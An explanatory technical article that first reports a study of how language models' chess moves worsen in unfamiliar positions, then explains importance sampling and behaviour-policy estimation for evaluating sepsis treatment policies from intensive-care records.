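Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested whether general-purpose language models play worse in unfamiliar positions. Here the model has to choose a good move itself, not predict a person's. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds:

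- **Familiar:** positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
- **Scrambled openings:** positions reached by ten random moves from each side and absent from the database.
- **Random boards:** kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The team used the chess engine Stockfish to measure how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. They capped the loss at 1,000 and assigned illegal moves the maximum.

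| Model and release date | Illegal moves: familiar | Scrambled | Random | Average loss: familiar | Scrambled | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning, August 2025 | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning, August 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 9 | 70 | 287 |
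| Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% | 35 | 434 | 830 |

The GPT rows use moves written as start and target squares, and the other two rows use standard chess notation. Results differed slightly between notations, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

Every model did worse as positions became less familiar. The illegal moves are stronger evidence of poor generalisation than the bad moves, because the rules are the same on every board, whereas good moves may be harder to find on some boards. Even Leela, which learned by playing itself and made no illegal moves, averaged a loss of between 4 and 54, depending on the kind of position.

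Besides being less familiar, the random boards have the player to move in check far more often, on 54 percent of boards compared with 0.4 percent of the familiar positions. Most illegal moves on random boards came from these positions. When the team left out positions in check, illegal moves were still more common on random boards than on scrambled openings, but the difference was smaller. Claude also ran out of space before finishing its answer on 200 of the random boards. Excluding those answers lowers its rate of illegal moves on random boards from 72 to 54 percent.

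The models date from March 2023 to February 2026, so the study doesn't cover later releases. All but one of the configurations ran with little or no reasoning. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves on scrambled openings, and its illegal-move rate on random boards fell from 65 to 12 percent. Pleiss and colleagues emphasise that reasoning brought a smaller proportional improvement per word on unfamiliar boards. But since reasoning removed most of the illegal moves, the study mainly shows the limits of these models' quick answers.

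Networks can learn to apply the rules on unfamiliar boards. Walker and Lyons trained small networks on human games to work out the board from a list of moves, then tested them on random legal games of the same length. Their smallest transformer (the type of network behind most language models) got the full position right 27 percent of the time on human games and 12 percent on random ones. The largest, with 37 million parameters, scored 99.96 and 97.4 percent. Like Othello-GPT, these networks trained on a great many games, and their task didn't require choosing good moves.

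### Why treatment evaluation needs the clinicians' probabilities

Hospitals can't safely try out every new treatment policy, so researchers estimate from old records how patients would have done under it. Importance sampling reweights those records. If the new policy would give a certain dose twice as often as clinicians did, each patient who received it has to count twice. A patient's total weight is the product of these ratios over all decisions:

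w = Π over t of π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_clinicians(a_t | s_t).

The records show which treatments clinicians gave but not the probabilities with which they chose them, so researchers have to estimate those probabilities for the denominator. A count table is useless for this when every patient has a different combination of measurements, because each row contains only one decision and the recorded treatment gets a probability of 1. The denominator is then always 1, and dividing by it doesn't correct for how common the treatment was.

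Small errors in the estimated probabilities can also multiply. Suppose that the new policy and the clinicians both give a certain dose with probability 0.10 at each of ten steps. A patient who received it every time should have a weight of 1. If the estimate for the clinicians is 0.05, each ratio is 2 instead of 1, and the patient's weight is 2^10, or 1,024.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which cancels an error only if all patients share it. If 999 other patients correctly have a weight of 1, the patient with the inflated weight accounts for just over half of the total weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², falls from 1,000 to about 4.

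The same absolute error does less harm for common treatments. If the true probability is 0.90 and the estimate is 0.85, the error inflates the weight by a factor of only 1.8 over ten steps. Accuracy therefore matters most for rare treatments, which have the least data.

Hanna and colleagues found that estimated probabilities can work better than true ones, but a poor model of the clinicians still adds errors.

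### Calibration and nearest neighbours

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, when a calibrated model gives a treatment a probability of 5 percent, clinicians give that treatment in about 5 percent of cases. A model can be badly calibrated even if the treatment it ranks as most likely is often the one clinicians give.

In an early study of this problem, *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) began with a simulated 15-step navigation task. They found that an average error of only 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could change the estimated value of a policy by more than 50 percent.

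The team then used intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each decision was one of 25 combinations of doses of two drugs. They compared four ways of estimating how likely clinicians were to choose each combination, including a nearest-neighbour method that averages the decisions made for similar patients. The table shows the average total variation distance from the reference probabilities, by severity of illness.

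| Severity score | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 5–9 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 10–13 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 14–23 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

All four methods did worse for the sickest patients than for the mildest cases, and the neural network's error doubled. There were fewer records of very sick patients, and the network sometimes gave high probabilities to the wrong treatments.

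This comparison probably favours nearest neighbours, because the reference probabilities also came from a nearest-neighbour estimate, made on separate data. Raghu and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they split the patients into two groups, used the records of one group to estimate the average outcome in the other, and compared this estimate with the actual average. With random groups, the mean squared error was 2.48 for nearest neighbours and 4.04 for the neural network. When the groups differed in how often patients received vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65.

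The advantage disappeared when the researchers combined importance sampling with a model that predicts outcomes directly. The errors were then almost identical (2.04 and 2.02 with random groups, and 3.90 for both methods with the other split), because the outcome model largely determined the estimates.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. In *POPCORN*, Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2020) used the same nearest-neighbour approach for intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Importance sampling had been reliable in their simulations, but its variance was too high for it to be usable on the real records. To address this, they favoured policies with a larger effective sample size and ruled out treatments that clinicians rarely gave. This makes the estimate more stable but limits the search to policies close to existing practice.

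### Time steps in sepsis treatment

Before estimating a policy, researchers must decide how often a decision occurs. Most studies of sepsis treatment divide a hospital stay into four-hour steps. Shorter steps can capture rapid changes in a patient's condition, but they create more decisions and so more ratios to multiply.

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays, each covering up to 80 hours. A neural network compressed each patient's history into 128 numbers, which a nearest-neighbour method used to estimate how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment. The number of neighbours was five times the square root of the number of recorded decisions, which gives about 1,600 for 100,000 decisions. Averaging over so many neighbours reduces noise but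 may hide how clinicians treat unusual cases.

They chose this method partly for its calibration, but set the number of neighbours using a score that measures only ranking. The score rises when patients who received a treatment have higher estimated probabilities for it than patients who did not. Halving every estimate for one treatment would leave the patients' ranking unchanged, but could multiply a weight by 1,024 over ten steps. Sun and Tang note that researchers have no agreed standard for judging these estimates.

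To evaluate a new policy, they multiplied the ratios for each patient and took a weighted average of the outcomes:

estimated value = Σ over patients of w_i · G_i / Σ over patients of w_i.

Here G_i is 100 if the patient survived and 0 otherwise, so the result is an estimated survival rate in percent. Three adjustments made the estimate more stable:

- At each time step, they rescaled the weights among patients whose records lasted that long.
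- They capped weights at 1.438^H for a record of H steps. The cap is 38 for ten steps but about 4 trillion for 80.
- They let the new policy follow its preferred treatment 90 percent of the time and imitate the clinicians otherwise.

Under the last rule, a patient's weight falls by a factor of ten each time the clinicians give a treatment the policy doesn't prefer. When they give the preferred treatment, the weight rises by a factor of 1.9 if that treatment's estimated probability was 0.5, and by a factor of 18 if it was 0.05. A few patients who received rare treatments that the policy prefers can therefore dominate the result.

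The table shows policies that Sun and Tang trained with nearest-neighbour estimates of the clinicians' behaviour. All the policies were evaluated on one-hour data. The survival rate under the clinicians was 94.1 percent.

| Time step of the policy | Estimated survival | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8% | 93.5–97.9% | 48 |
| 2 hours | 96.3% | 94.1–98.0% | 47 |
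| 4 hours | 97.6% | 94.0–99.4% | 26 |
| 8 hours | 93.3% | 91.6–96.4% | 50 |

The test data contained about 2,750 stays, so these estimates effectively use less than 2 percent of them. On eight-hour data, the effective sample sizes were above 300. Sun and Tang conclude that policies with one-hour and two-hour steps were the best and most stable overall, but the evidence for this is weak because the intervals in the table all overlap. Across all 16 combinations of policy and data, only one interval was entirely above the clinicians' survival rate, and by a small margin.

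Policies trained with a neural-network estimate of the clinicians' behaviour were less stable. One had an estimated survival rate of 96.9 percent with an effective sample size of 2.2. Since about 94 percent of patients survive, any two patients probably both survived, whatever their treatment. If researchers select the policy with the highest estimate, they may pick one whose estimate depends on a few survivors. To prevent this, Sun and Tang required a minimum effective sample size, but they had to choose the threshold by hand.

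### What the records leave out

Nobody knows the clinicians' true probabilities, so researchers can't directly measure the error in an estimate. They can check whether clinicians gave a treatment in 5 percent of the new cases where the model predicted 5 percent. But a model could pass this test while predicting 5 percent for everyone in a group where the true probability is 1 percent for half the patients and 9 percent for the rest.

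Doctors also see things that aren't in the records, such as how a patient looks or responds to questions. Suppose some patients have identical records, but half look seriously ill. Doctors give a drug to 90 percent of those who look ill and 10 percent of the others. Survival is 60 percent among those who look ill and 90 percent among the others, with or without the drug.

In the records, half of all patients receive the drug, so an estimated treatment probability of 0.5 for every patient is perfectly calibrated. But 63 percent of treated patients survive, compared with 87 percent of untreated ones. Importance sampling with this estimate would suggest that never giving the drug raises survival from 75 to 87 percent, when it would leave survival unchanged. More records of the same kind would make the result more precise but would not correct the error.

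A patient's history can supply some of the missing information. Futoma and colleagues argue that current measurements alone are not enough for good treatment decisions, and Sun and Tang's network summarises everything recorded so far. Neither approach can recover unrecorded information unless it is reflected in other measurements or treatments.

The omission is less serious if the goal is only to predict treatments from the same records. The best forecast from the records for these patients is 50 percent, with a log loss of 0.69, compared with 0.33 for someone who could also see how the patients looked. But if the drug helped only the patients who look ill, a learner that copied the 50 percent rate would treat half of the patients who don't need it and fail to treat half of those who do.
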